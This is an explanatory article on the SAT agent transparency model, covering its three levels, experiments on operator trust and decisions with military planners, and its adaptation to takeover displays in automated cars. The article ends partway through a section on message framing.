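# The Army's agent transparency model in automated driving, industrial robotics and explainable AI

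## What is the Army's agent transparency model?

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT model, is a framework for deciding what a machine should show the person who supervises it. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida published it in April 2014. The model sorts information about the machine into three levels: its current and proposed actions, the reasons for them, and its predictions of what will happen next. Researchers first used the model to design displays for military robots and for the software that plans their movements, and have since applied it to displays for automated cars and factory robots. They have also used its levels to organise explanations in explainable AI, the field that aims to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people.

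"Agent" in the model's name means a machine or program that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Both a robot that picks its own path and a planning program without a physical body are agents.

### One operator, several vehicles

Armed forces want fewer people per unmanned vehicle, ideally one operator supervising several vehicles of different kinds. Software then has to do most of the planning, and the operator judges plans instead of steering. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, described the strain this puts on operators. Those watching many vehicles can lose track of the situation, rely too heavily on the software or let their own skills fade. They also struggle to work out why a complex system made a given decision, and may then doubt sound decisions.

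*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), the report that introduced the model, uses IMPACT as one of its cases. IMPACT is a US Defense Department project to build an interface for supervising a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. The operator or the software picks a "play", a template for a common manoeuvre. Planning algorithms, machine-learning components and an intelligent agent then work out a plan, and the operator has to decide whether to use it. A plan that sends a distant vehicle and leaves a nearer one idle looks like a mistake unless the screen also shows that the nearer vehicle lacks the equipment for the task.

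### Where the model came from

The model's three levels come from Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, meaning a person's knowledge of a changing environment. Endsley divided it into perceiving the relevant things, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what they will do in the near future. A fighter pilot perceives three enemy aircraft, comprehends their goal from their spacing and position, and projects how likely they are to attack. Chen and colleagues asked what a display must contain for a person to reach that kind of knowledge about an agent.

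The model draws on the belief-desire-intention framework from computer science, which Rao and Georgeff set out in 1995 as a way to describe rational agents. In this framework, beliefs are a program's stored information about the world, desires are its goals, and intentions are the goals it has committed to achieving. The program updates its beliefs from sensors and messages, selects a goal and carries out a plan. It holds its beliefs, desires and intentions separately, so a display could present each of them at any moment.

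The model draws on three factors that Lee and See listed in 2004 in their research on trust in automation: purpose, process and performance. The operator of an unmanned vehicle, for example, should know what the vehicle is for (such as spotting threats along a route), whether its algorithm suits the job (whether it identifies threats or only watches an area) and how well it works, including the terrain on which it tends to fail. Lee later proposed that interfaces show all three, with their history, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm the operator.

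### The three levels

Chen and colleagues defined agent transparency as a "descriptive quality of an interface", meaning how well it lets an operator understand an intelligent agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning process. By this definition, publishing a robot's source code would not make the robot transparent if the soldier beside it still could not tell what it was about to do.

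A convoy can illustrate the levels. Three vehicles, one with a crew and two without, are following a planned route through a town when the planning agent proposes a detour.

**Level 1** is basic information about the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. For the convoy, a map shows where the vehicles are and where they are heading, and gauges show speed and fuel. A dashed line marks the detour and turns solid once the operator confirms it.

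**Level 2** is the agent's reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints and affordances it considers when planning them. An affordance is a helpful feature of the surroundings, such as a clear line of sight. Here the display also shows that dense fog lies across the original road, and that one vehicle has too little fuel for the longer of two detours. In a design that Chen and colleagues took from Kilgore and Voshell, fuel appears as a stack of blocks with a red line at the refuelling limit, so the operator can see at a glance which plans would push a vehicle below it.

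At **Level 3**, the agent shows the consequences it predicts, the likelihood of success or failure, and any uncertainty in those predictions. The convoy's operator now sees an expected arrival time for each vehicle and the chance that all three get through. Wide margins around the projected path mark the stretches where the prediction is uncertain, and a warning colour shows that the weather report used in the plan is several hours old.

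The boundaries between the levels are not firm. Chen and colleagues put an agent's history of past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3, and they listed its planning process under Level 1 although reasoning belongs to Level 2. Two designers could follow the model and still assign the same information to different levels, which makes results harder to compare across experiments.

### Separate kinds of information

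In Endsley's account of situation awareness, a person must perceive and comprehend a situation before projecting what it will become. Chen and colleagues instead defined their levels as different aspects of transparency, and an interface may not need all of them. They suggested that when time is short, an operator may be able to decide well enough from the proposed action (Level 1) and the projected outcome (Level 3), without the reasoning between them. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) also treats the levels as independent, and extended the model to two-way communication between person and agent.

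For a designer, this is the most useful claim in the model, because information takes effort to read. Chen and colleagues expected workload, the mental effort a task demands, to rise as displays filled up. They thought Level 3 could offset some of that increase, since the machine calculates the chances of success so the operator doesn't have to. Leaving out the reasons would save the operator more effort.

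In 2017, however, Bhaskara pointed out that nobody had tested the suggestion. Researchers usually added the levels cumulatively, comparing Level 1 alone with Levels 1 and 2, and then with all three, so no group saw the action and the forecast without the reasons. This design can show whether more information helps, but if people do best with all three levels, it can't show whether they would have done as well with only the action and the forecast.

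### Trust that matches the machine

Chen and colleagues aimed for calibrated trust, which is high when the agent is reliable, low when it is unreliable and moderate when it is somewhere between. They rejected greater trust as a goal and wrote that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency". A display that reveals a poor agent's weaknesses should make people trust it less.

They set out what this means for behaviour in a table that crosses the quality of the agent's advice with the operator's response.

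| The agent's advice | The operator's response | Use of the agent | Trust | Signal-detection term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Proper use | Calibrated | Hit |
| Right | Overrides | Disuse | Distrust | Miss |
| Wrong | Overrides and corrects it | Proper disuse | Calibrated | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse | Overtrust | False alarm |
| Wrong | Overrides, but with another mistake | Error | Error | Error |

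The last column draws on signal detection theory, which scores yes-or-no judgements by measuring a person's readiness to say yes separately from their ability to tell good cases from bad. If an agent is right two times out of three, an operator who accepts all its advice is also right two-thirds of the time, with every possible hit and every possible false alarm. A display that merely makes the agent look competent pushes people towards that pattern, and an experimenter who counted only acceptances would conclude that the display worked. To meet the standard in the table, a transparent display has to increase both acceptance of right advice and rejection of wrong advice.

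### How experimenters measure the effects

Researchers measure decisions by counting acceptances and rejections. They use three kinds of instrument to measure the states of mind behind those decisions, though not every experiment includes all three.

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what a person knows in the middle of a task by freezing the simulation and asking questions. Selkowitz and colleagues used it with the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot that carries supplies for foot soldiers. They paused the simulation whenever the robot met an obstacle and asked participants about the robot's status, reasoning and projected outcomes.

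Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire about how hard the task felt, which participants fill in afterward. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, then compare the six in pairs so that the ones that mattered most to them count most in the total.

On trust scales, participants rate how much they agree with statements about the system, typically on seven points. A modified version of the widely used scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury measures trust separately for the stages of the system's work, from gathering information to carrying out a decision. A trust score alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because high trust is appropriate only when the agent is good. Researchers therefore need to compare the score with the agent's actual reliability or the participant's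 actual choices.

### The planner experiments

The best-known support for the model comes from an experiment by Mercado and colleagues that used a simulated version of the IMPACT planner. College students supervised unmanned vehicles defending a base. For each mission, the agent offered two plans and recommended Plan A, though its recommendation was sometimes wrong. Participants weighed vehicle speed, coverage and capabilities against incoming intelligence messages, then accepted Plan A or chose Plan B.

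The simplest display showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasons, in text and in a wheel graphic whose wedges represented the factors behind the recommendation. The third also added uncertainty, such as a note that the effect of fog on speed was unknown. Bhaskara reported that participants accepted good advice about 76% of the time with the plan alone, 87% with reasons added and 89% with uncertainty added too. They rejected bad advice about 55%, 67% and 81% of the time, respectively.

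Both rates rose, so the additions did more than persuade participants to accept advice. Adding reasons helped about equally with good and bad advice, whereas adding uncertainty helped a lot with catching bad advice but did almost nothing for good advice. Neither addition slowed participants down or raised their NASA-TLX workload scores. The experiment cannot show how useful forecasts are. Its fullest display counted as Level 3, but Bhaskara describes the new material in it as uncertainty about the recommendation, with little about expected outcomes.

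Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, tested projections and uncertainty separately in a follow-up with a slightly different interface. The plainest display already contained the plan and the reasons. The next added projections, such as which drone would arrive first. The last added what the agent did not know and what it assumed in order to proceed, for example that a search would be short because the missing man would turn up quickly. Performance was again best with the fullest display, and workload again did not rise. But this time response time increased significantly as information was added, and the summary of the experiment in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* attributed this to the time operators spent reading and processing it. A base commander comparing plans may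 be able to accept the delay, but it is a bigger problem for the hurried operator Chen and colleagues had in mind when they suggested dropping the reasons.

Transparency affected trust less consistently than it affected decisions in these experiments. Mercado's participants trusted the agent's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the bare plan, even though the fullest display also best helped them reject its mistakes. These findings can be compatible, since people may come to trust an agent that discloses its uncertainty. But in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two experiments with SAT-based displays, trust rose with added information only up to a point, and displaying uncertainty did not increase it further.

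*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a later systematic review, also found indications that people perform better when a system gives reasons for its proposals. It concluded that an adequately designed display should bring this benefit without adding mental workload, although the effects vary with the task, the type of agent and the amount of information.

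### RoboLeader and the time stamp

An experiment with a route-planning agent named RoboLeader showed that a display can easily lose the benefit. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people supervised a simulated three-vehicle convoy while watching camera feeds for threats and answering messages from command. RoboLeader proposed 18 detours over three missions, and six of them were wrong. Participants could catch the wrong ones because messages from command made clear whether a hazard on the original road was real or had cleared. They were told only that the alternative road was at least as safe.

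Each participant saw one of three kinds of message. Twenty people saw only RoboLeader's recommendation to change route. Another twenty also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The remaining twenty saw the recommendation, the reason and how long ago the information had come in (one, four or six hours).

Participants who were given no reason accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong suggestions, roughly what they would have accepted by chance. Those given a reason accepted 1.14, and those given both the reason and the time stamp accepted 2.65. Six of the eight people who accepted every wrong suggestion were in the group without reasons.

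Total scores showed a similar but weaker pattern. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have made 12 correct choices out of 18. The three groups averaged 14.1, 15.7 and 14.7, and the gain from reasons fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The finding about wrong suggestions is narrower but better supported, and it is the most relevant to overtrust.

The time stamp, though accurate, may have done harm because it left participants to judge whether fog reported four hours earlier was still there while they were doing several other jobs. Wright and colleagues treated the time stamp as additional reasoning. Under the 2014 definitions it fits better at Level 3, where Chen and colleagues placed the age of a weather report among the limits on a plan's reliability. Participants were given information for estimating uncertainty, but not the estimate itself. Mercado's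 display, by contrast, stated what was uncertain, and people using it got better at rejecting bad advice.

In a companion analysis of eye movements, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) identified two likely causes of the same mistake. People who were not shown the agent's reasons were probably complacent and accepted its suggestions with little scrutiny. People who were shown time stamps were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information and struggled to use it in their decision.

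The trust scores support Chen and colleagues' warning against treating trust as the goal. The group given reasons alone handled RoboLeader best but trusted it least. On a scale from 12 to 84, its average trust score was 54.4, compared with 58.6 for the group without reasons and 61.6 for the group with the time stamp, though only the difference from the time-stamp group was statistically significant. Lower trust is roughly what good calibration should produce when an agent is wrong one time in three. In Mercado's results, by contrast, better decisions went with higher trust. Together, the findings suggest that a trust questionnaire is a poor guide to whether people use an agent well.

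NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ between the groups, but with 20 people in each group the experiment was likely to detect only fairly large differences. The model is supposed to work by improving situation awareness, yet reasons did not significantly improve participants' comprehension of events, which Wright and colleagues tested during the simulation with questions disguised as requests from command. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that reasons improved decisions than that they improved understanding. Bhaskara also criticized the early studies because few measured situation awareness and none checked whether operators had formed an accurate picture of how the agent worked.

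In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about both the original road and the detour. The agent's reasons now had little effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions, and individual differences, such as a self-reported tendency to complacency, mattered more. An agent's explanations seem to help operators most when they have few other ways to check its advice.

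## How were the levels translated for people in automated cars?

Researchers who applied the SAT model to cars had to adapt it from trained military operators who compare plans to people who may be reading a message when something changes on the road. How much a person in an automated car needs to know depends on how much of the driving the car does, which the industry describes with a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

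### Levels of driving automation

At SAE Levels 0 to 2, the human driver watches the road the whole time, even when a Level 2 system is steering and controlling speed. At Levels 3 to 5, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the automated system performs the entire driving task.

In Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, those three levels differ in who deals with a situation the system cannot handle. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system drives in certain conditions and the human must respond to its requests for help. At Level 4, high automation, the system still drives only in certain conditions but does not depend on the human responding. At Level 5, full automation, it drives wherever and whenever a human driver could.

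Researchers call the car's request for help a takeover request. SAE International's *Automated driving*, an early summary of the scale, uses the term "request to intervene" and defines it as a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. A person in a conditionally automated car, the standard's "fallback-ready user", can therefore look away from the road but has to stay ready to take over. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* adds that this user must be alert to vehicle failures that affect the driving.

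Conditional automation (Level 3) and high automation (Level 4) overlap somewhat. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the 2021 revision of the standard allows some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to the people inside at Level 4. At Level 4, though, safety does not depend on anyone responding to the alert.

SAE's level numbers are unrelated to the SAT model's, so a car at SAE Level 4 might show its passengers only SAT Level 1 information. Using the names "conditional automation" and "high automation" instead of SAE's numbers avoids confusing the two scales.

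### From operator to driver

According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the military operator is frequently the final authority and often has information the agent lacks. For example, an operator who has read an intelligence report might tell the agent to ignore one of the constraints behind its plan.

The driver of a conditionally automated car supervises one vehicle and usually hasn't approved its manoeuvres. When a takeover request comes, the driver has seconds to look up, grasp the situation and steer. At that moment the car probably has more information about the road than the driver. Unlike an operator at a remote screen, though, the driver may be able to see the problem by glancing through the windscreen.

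Drivers also lack the operator's training, and a carmaker can't assume that every buyer, let alone every taxi passenger, has taken a course. Chen and colleagues warned that people misread probabilities, especially very high and very low ones. They recommended showing ranges or graphics instead of bare percentages, and giving specialised training to people who use displays that show uncertainty. Training seems to matter in cars too. In *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, a review of 135 papers, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) cite an experiment in which trained drivers reacted faster to emergencies and had better-calibrated trust than untrained ones.

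The driver's decision is also different. Chen and colleagues drew on a distinction between compliance, which means acting when an alert appears, and reliance, which means taking no precautions when there is no alert. A driver complies by taking the wheel on request and relies on the car by reading while it drives. These require different information, because a steady indication of how well the automation is working helps the driver decide whether to keep reading, while a takeover request has to produce the right action quickly.

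Several of the model's assumptions still hold after these changes. A driver still needs to know what the car is doing, why, and what is likely to follow. Calibrated trust is still the right aim, since a driver who trusts the car too much may respond late and one who trusts it too little will take over unnecessarily. The claim that the levels are separate kinds of information matters even more when the driver has little time to read. The assumptions that no longer hold are that the person is already paying attention, understands the display and has time to judge a proposal before the agent acts on it.

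Designers have responded partly by changing how they present information. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe light strips at the edge of the driver's view, vibrating seats and belts that signal uncertainty, and changes to background music that indicate how reliable the automation is. All of these can convey Level 3 information to someone who isn't looking at a screen, but they give much less detail than the maps and text of the military displays, and none can easily convey a reason.

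### Messages for a lane closure

Suppose roadworks close the lane ahead of two cars. The first is conditionally automated and cannot follow the temporary lane markings, so its driver must take over. The second is highly automated and can get past the roadworks without help. Under the original definitions, the cars' messages might read as follows.

| SAT level | Conditional automation: the driver must respond | High automation: the driver need not respond |
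|---|---|---|
| Level 1: current state and proposed action | "Automated driving ends in 10 seconds. Take the wheel." | "Moving to the left lane." |
| Level 2: reasons and constraints | "Roadworks ahead. Temporary lane markings unclear." | "Roadworks close this lane in 300 metres." |
| Level 3: projected outcome and uncertainty | "Without a driver, the car will stop in this lane." | "Arriving about 4 minutes late, or 10 if the queue grows." |

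"Take the wheel" does not fit the model well, because it is an instruction rather than information about the agent. The military planner made a proposal and waited for an answer, whereas the conditionally automated car is handing the driving over to the human. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues give a similar example from earlier studies, a message telling the driver that automated driving is about to end because of busy intersections, and to switch to manual mode and proceed with caution. The message gives the car's state, a reason and an instruction, but no forecast.

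The closed lane is enough to explain why the second car changes lanes, but not why the first car needs a driver, since a more capable system could go round. To understand that, the driver has to know about the markings. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues distinguish takeovers caused by road conditions or unexpected events from those caused by faults in sensors, computing or communications, which the driver cannot see by looking outside. If a sensor failed just before the roadworks, a driver who looked up and saw cones would probably guess the wrong cause.

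At Level 3, the first car's message is about safety and the second's is about convenience. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues similarly say that under full automation, transparency may no longer be critical to safety and mainly serves trust and comfort. But they group SAE Levels 1 to 3 together and make the driver responsible for watching the road in all of them, although under SAE's definitions the system monitors the road at Level 3. A display designed for someone already watching the road can leave out much of what a person looking up from a phone would need.

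Showing all three messages is not necessarily best in either car. Reading them would take part of the first driver's 10 seconds, and simulator experiments have tested whether reading the reasons is worth that time. The second car has no such deadline, but it changes lanes often. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report that explanations of routine manoeuvres can build trust among new users but soon become overwhelming. They cite a display from the robotaxi company Waymo that appears when the car has stopped for longer than usual. It reads "Yielding to pedestrians!" and shows where the pedestrians are.

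### Is the next manoeuvre a plan or a projection?

In the original model, "Moving to the left lane" belongs in Level 1 with the agent's other proposed actions. The 2018 update also puts plans in Level 1.

To the driver, the same message about a lane change can look like a projection, because projection in Endsley's sense concerns a person's surroundings, which for a driver include the car. A designer who starts from the agent will treat the lane change as the car's current intention, while one who starts from the driver's awareness will treat it as a future event. The published frameworks for cars do not settle on one approach.

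Of the three, the review by Tekkesinoglu and colleagues follows the SAT model most closely. It takes three "layers" of transparency from the 2018 update and illustrates them with a car at a traffic light. The first layer is the message that the car is stopping, the second adds that the light is red, and the third adds that a crowded crossing may delay the car's departure.

When they sort the research into these layers, however, some of the content changes level. They put trajectory planning in Layer 1, including arrows or a coloured "carpet" that show the car's path, but manoeuvre planning in Layer 2. Estimated arrival time goes into Layer 1 with speed and navigation, although the military researchers put a robot's projected time to its destination in Level 3. "Construction site!" is also in Layer 1 because it is a short cue about the driving situation. In the lane-closure example, the same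 words would explain the manoeuvre and so belong to Level 2. Layer 3 mainly covers the car's uncertainty and the limits of its abilities, and says much less about what will happen to the journey.

*Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel, 2024) uses the SAT model as one part of a larger framework. It treats a ride as a joint action, in which person and car coordinate to reach a goal. What the car should communicate depends on the goal, the driving context, the person's traits and current state, and the "AV traits", meaning the features of the autonomous vehicle that affect how it acts and how people can interact with it. The content of all three SAT levels falls under AV traits. Each goal has a checklist of conditions, which Kaufman and colleagues call a success function. For example, safe transport requires the passenger to rely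 on the car appropriately, which requires knowing when to trust it.

They illustrate this with a fictional mother and her 15-year-old son in a robotaxi on a rainy day. The car tells them that it has never crashed, but the mother remains uneasy. It then displays the vehicles it has detected, along with their projected paths and its own, and this satisfies her. The son is learning to drive and wants to know why the car is changing lanes. The answer is that it is preparing to turn left at the next light.

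Under the original definitions, the mother's display mixes two levels. The robotaxi's own path is a plan and belongs to Level 1, while the predicted paths of other vehicles belong to Level 3. The son's explanation also mixes levels, because the reason for the lane change (Level 2) is the turn the car plans to make afterwards (Level 1). In a sequence of manoeuvres, each step is often the reason for the one before it. Kaufman and colleagues report no experiment, so the story shows how designers might apply the framework but not whether real passengers would respond this way.

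*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) uses similar levels but adapts them from Sanneman and Shah's framework for explainable AI, which also builds on Endsley. It does not cite the Army report. Level 1 is the action the car has chosen, and Level 2 is the cause of that action. Level 3 is what the car would do if the scene changed, for example if a worker stepped into the open lane. In the SAT model, Level 3 is instead a forecast of what will happen in the actual situation.

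Atakishiyev and colleagues write the information in an explanation as

*I*ₑ = (*s*, *a*, *f*, *t*)

where *s* is the traffic scene, *a* the chosen action, *f* the factor that caused it and *t* the time at which the car delivers the explanation. For the highly automated car, *s* is the road with one lane closed, *a* is the move to the left, *f* is the closure and *t* might be a few seconds before the move. The formula has no term for an outcome or for uncertainty. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that Levels 1 and 2 are more essential to users, who care most about the scene the car is actually in.

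Their experiment does not test that suggestion. They showed LLaVA, an AI model that answers questions about images, five scenes from recorded drives and asked it to explain what the car did in each. They also asked misleading questions, such as why a car that was going straight was turning right, and LLaVA made up reasons for turns that never happened. Twenty people then judged the answers in an online questionnaire. All 20 preferred an explanation before a manoeuvre, and 17 said that wrong answers would make them feel less safe. These are stated preferences from people who were not in a car, and the questionnaire did not ask about forecasts. Still, the preference for early explanations suggests that passengers want to know the car's next move, which in this framework is the chosen action at Level 1.

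The table compares where each framework puts the same content.

| Content | Chen and colleagues | Tekkesinoglu and colleagues | Kaufman and colleagues | Atakishiyev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car's next manoeuvre | Level 1 | Layer 1 for the path, Layer 2 for manoeuvre planning | A plan in their summary of SAT, a projection in their example | Level 1 |
| The reason for it | Level 2 | Layer 2 | Reasoning | Level 2 |
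| Arrival time | Level 3 | Layer 1 | No category | No category |
| Uncertainty | Level 3 | Layer 3 | Projection | No category |
| What the car would do if the scene changed | No category | Layer 2 | No category | Level 3 |

These differences affect how to read the experiments. If a "Level 3" display announces the next lane change and drivers do better with it, the result supports telling people the car's plans but gives little evidence about showing forecasts or uncertainty. The suggestion that people in a hurry might need only Levels 1 and 3 also means something different, because a Level 1 without plans contains little more than the car's current state. Researchers who design displays for factory robots have also moved plans to a different level.

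The original division still works for cars if designers separate the car's planned actions from its predictions. "Moving to the left lane in 200 metres" describes a planned action and prepares people for the car's movement. "There may be no gap before the barrier" is a prediction about whether the plan will succeed, which gives a driver reason to get ready to step in.

### Use in the car industry

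The SAT model's documented use in cars is limited to research. There is no clear evidence that any carmaker, standards body or regulator has adopted it. The closest link to a manufacturer is Azra Habibovic, who co-wrote the 2024 review and works for the truck maker Scania. One of Atakishiyev's co-authors works for Huawei's Canadian subsidiary, but their framework does not come from the Army model.

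The review also describes a transparency standard with its own levels, from the engineering association IEEE. The lower levels call for documentation of things such as the system's expected behaviour and use of sensor data before anyone uses it. The higher levels require the system to answer users' questions. The standard therefore ranks its levels by how a person gets information, whereas the SAT model divides its levels by what the information is about.

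Some regulations require similar information without using the model. Regulation 171, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers systems that assist a driver who remains engaged in driving. The 2024 text requires the car to inform the driver in good time when it detects that it is approaching a limit of the system, which is Level 3 information in SAT terms. When the system proposes a manoeuvre for the driver to confirm, the car must show a visual signal and may not begin the manoeuvre unless the driver agrees. The system must have a justifiable reason for the proposal, but that rule does not itself require the car to display the reason.

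This arrangement is closer to the military planner than anything in conditional or high automation, because the person again judges a proposal before the machine acts. It may become less common, because GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists adopted amendments that provide for manoeuvres the system initiates.

Rules for more automated cars are newer. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The draft included provisions on the safety of interactions between the user and the system, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

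*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the automotive technology company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules separate systems that need a person to take over on request from those that do not. The first kind must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds. The check sends information from the human to the machine, the direction that the 2018 update added to the SAT model.

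## Do drivers take over better when the car explains itself?

A driver can take the wheel quickly and still steer badly, so researchers measure the speed and the quality of a takeover separately. Takeover time runs from the car's request until the driver brakes, steers or switches off the automation. Takeover quality is how well the driver then drives, including how sharply the car swerves, how well it keeps to its lane and how close it comes to a collision. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe, because the driver's understanding of the situation also matters. An explanation could also make people like or trust the car without changing how they drive.

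### All at once or on request

Zang and Jeon (2022), in *The Effects of Transparency and Reliability of In-Vehicle Intelligent Agents*, used the SAT model to write messages for a conditionally automated car. At Virginia Tech, 27 college students sat in a driving simulator with a humanoid robot to their right. The robot commented on events along the road and asked the driver to take over when necessary. Zang and Jeon analysed data from 25 of the students, excluding one who gave false licence details and one who drove manually throughout.

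Each message had up to three parts: what was happening or what the driver should do, why the driver should listen, and how the car got this information. On one drive the robot gave all the parts at once. On the other it gave only the first part, such as "Please take over", and the driver could say "more information" up to twice to hear the rest. The information was all accurate for 13 drivers and 60% accurate for the other 12.

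In SAT terms, "what" is Level 1 and "why" is Level 2. An explanation of how the car detected something is also closer to reasoning than to a forecast, so these messages contained little Level 3 information. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, an eye-tracking study of a takeover display based on the SAT model, instead uses "how" for the manoeuvre the car recommends to the driver. The study matches this to projection, although a recommended manoeuvre is an instruction rather than a forecast.

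How the robot delivered its information had no significant effect on takeover time, situation awareness or trust. The table lists the measures that did differ significantly. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in a measure that an effect accounts for, after setting aside the variation due to other effects.

| Measure | Comparison | Averages | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sideways acceleration after takeover (drivers given accurate information) | All at once / on request | 1.11 / 0.75 m/s² | 0.063, for the interaction of delivery and accuracy |
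| Score on questions about what was on the road | Accurate / partly inaccurate | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.146 |
| Effort (NASA-TLX) | Accurate / partly inaccurate | 26.4 / 41.0 | 0.17 |
| Physical demand (NASA-TLX) | All at once / on request | 18.8 / 23.0 | 0.22 |
| Perceived intelligence, out of 5 | All at once / on request | 4.04 / 3.80 | 0.19 |
| Perceived competence, out of 7 | All at once / on request | 5.30 / 4.93 | 0.15 |
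| Perceived warmth, out of 7 | All at once / on request | 2.86 / 3.65 | 0.17 |

The only difference in driving was in sideways acceleration, which is higher when a driver swerves more sharply. Drivers with accurate information swerved more sharply when they got it all at once. The averages were reversed when the information was partly inaccurate, but that difference was not significant. Zang and Jeon cautiously suggested that full and accurate information made drivers more confident.

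This result is weak evidence. The printed effect size of 0.063 does not match the reported F statistic, which implies about 0.18. Zang and Jeon also tested about a dozen driving measures, each for an effect of delivery, an effect of accuracy and an interaction between the two. With that many tests, one or two significant results are likely by chance.

The robot's accuracy had a clearer effect on what drivers noticed. On the SAGAT questions, drivers with the accurate robot scored higher on perception, but not significantly higher on comprehension or projection.

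Neither delivery nor accuracy changed scores on the trust questionnaire. Zang and Jeon offered two possible reasons. Most of the drivers were new to the simulator and may have begun with high trust, and the robot's messages sometimes admitted a fault, such as a sensor malfunction, which may have protected trust when something went wrong. The experiment may also have missed a real effect, because with groups of 13 and 12 it could reliably detect only between-group differences larger than about one standard deviation.

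### What the comparison can show

Both of Zang and Jeon's drives offered the same information, so the experiment tests how a car should deliver an explanation, not which SAT levels it should include. The drives still differed in what drivers heard. On the on-request drive, drivers asked for more information on fewer than 20% of the occasions when they could, and otherwise heard only the "what". But they chose when to ask, and may have asked mainly when a situation confused them, so a difference between the drives can't be attributed to the missing reasons.

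The order of the drives is a bigger problem. Every driver had the all-at-once robot first, because Zang and Jeon wanted people to know what they could ask for on the second drive. Drivers tend to take over faster with practice, so practice could have cancelled out a real advantage of hearing everything at once. It could also explain why drivers with accurate information swerved less sharply with the on-request robot. Zang and Jeon balanced the routes and the two robots across the two kinds of delivery, but this does not remove the effect of practice.

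The experiment also had no drivers without the robot or with only an alarm, so it cannot show whether a spoken explanation is better than the chime and dashboard symbol that a carmaker might otherwise use.

### A second group of drivers

Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, ran a similar experiment in the same laboratory, with the same model of simulator and the same two robots. The all-at-once drive again came first. The 30 participants were a different sample, with an average age of 24.6, compared with 21.2 for the 25 drivers in the earlier analysis. Half heard only accurate information, and half heard information that was 67% accurate. Taylor and colleagues cite the 2022 results as earlier work. The first experiment in Zang's (2023) master's thesis, *The Effects of System Transparency and Reliability on Drivers'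 Perception and Performance*, matches the 2022 study, so it does not count as a replication.

Delivery again did not affect takeover time, but accuracy did. Drivers took an average of 1.54 seconds to take over with the accurate robot and 2.45 seconds with the inaccurate one (partial eta squared = 0.15). At 100 km/h, a car travels about 25 metres in the extra 0.9 seconds.

Taylor and colleagues started timing when the robot finished saying "please take over", whereas Zang and Jeon started when the robot began its command, so the times from the two experiments are not directly comparable. In the 2023 experiment, the robot gave its reasons after the command, so many drivers had probably begun to act before it finished explaining. That may be why it made no difference whether the reasons followed automatically.

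Taylor and colleagues measured "behavioral trust" by counting how often drivers complied with a takeover request. When the robot gave its full explanation at once, compliance did not depend on the robot's accuracy. When drivers had to ask for more, they complied less often with the inaccurate robot than with the accurate one (*p* = 0.035). The researchers concluded that full explanations had kept drivers from adjusting their trust to the robot's accuracy, and warned that this could lead to overreliance.

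This conclusion has two problems. Drivers ignored only nine of the experiment's 240 requests, so the difference depends on very few decisions. The requests also came at events such as roadworks and fog, where taking the wheel was sensible even if part of the message was false. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, a person who follows correct advice is using the agent properly. To show overtrust, an experiment would need some requests that the driver should refuse.

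The 2022 study does not support the conclusion either. Compliance was lowest, at 84%, when the robot gave accurate information all at once, and reached 100% when it gave inaccurate information all at once. None of the differences was significant.

### Does a reason make the takeover faster?

*Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers' Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared messages that included a reason with messages that left it out. In a simulator, 31 young drivers in China each made four short trips, and on each trip they had seven seconds to respond to an accident ahead.

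The four messages differed in whether they mentioned the accident and whether they described the benefit of slowing down (a gain) or the harm of not slowing down (a loss). The gain message that mentioned the accident was "An accident ahead, slowing down = fewer collisions", and the loss message that left it out was "Not slowing down = more collisions".

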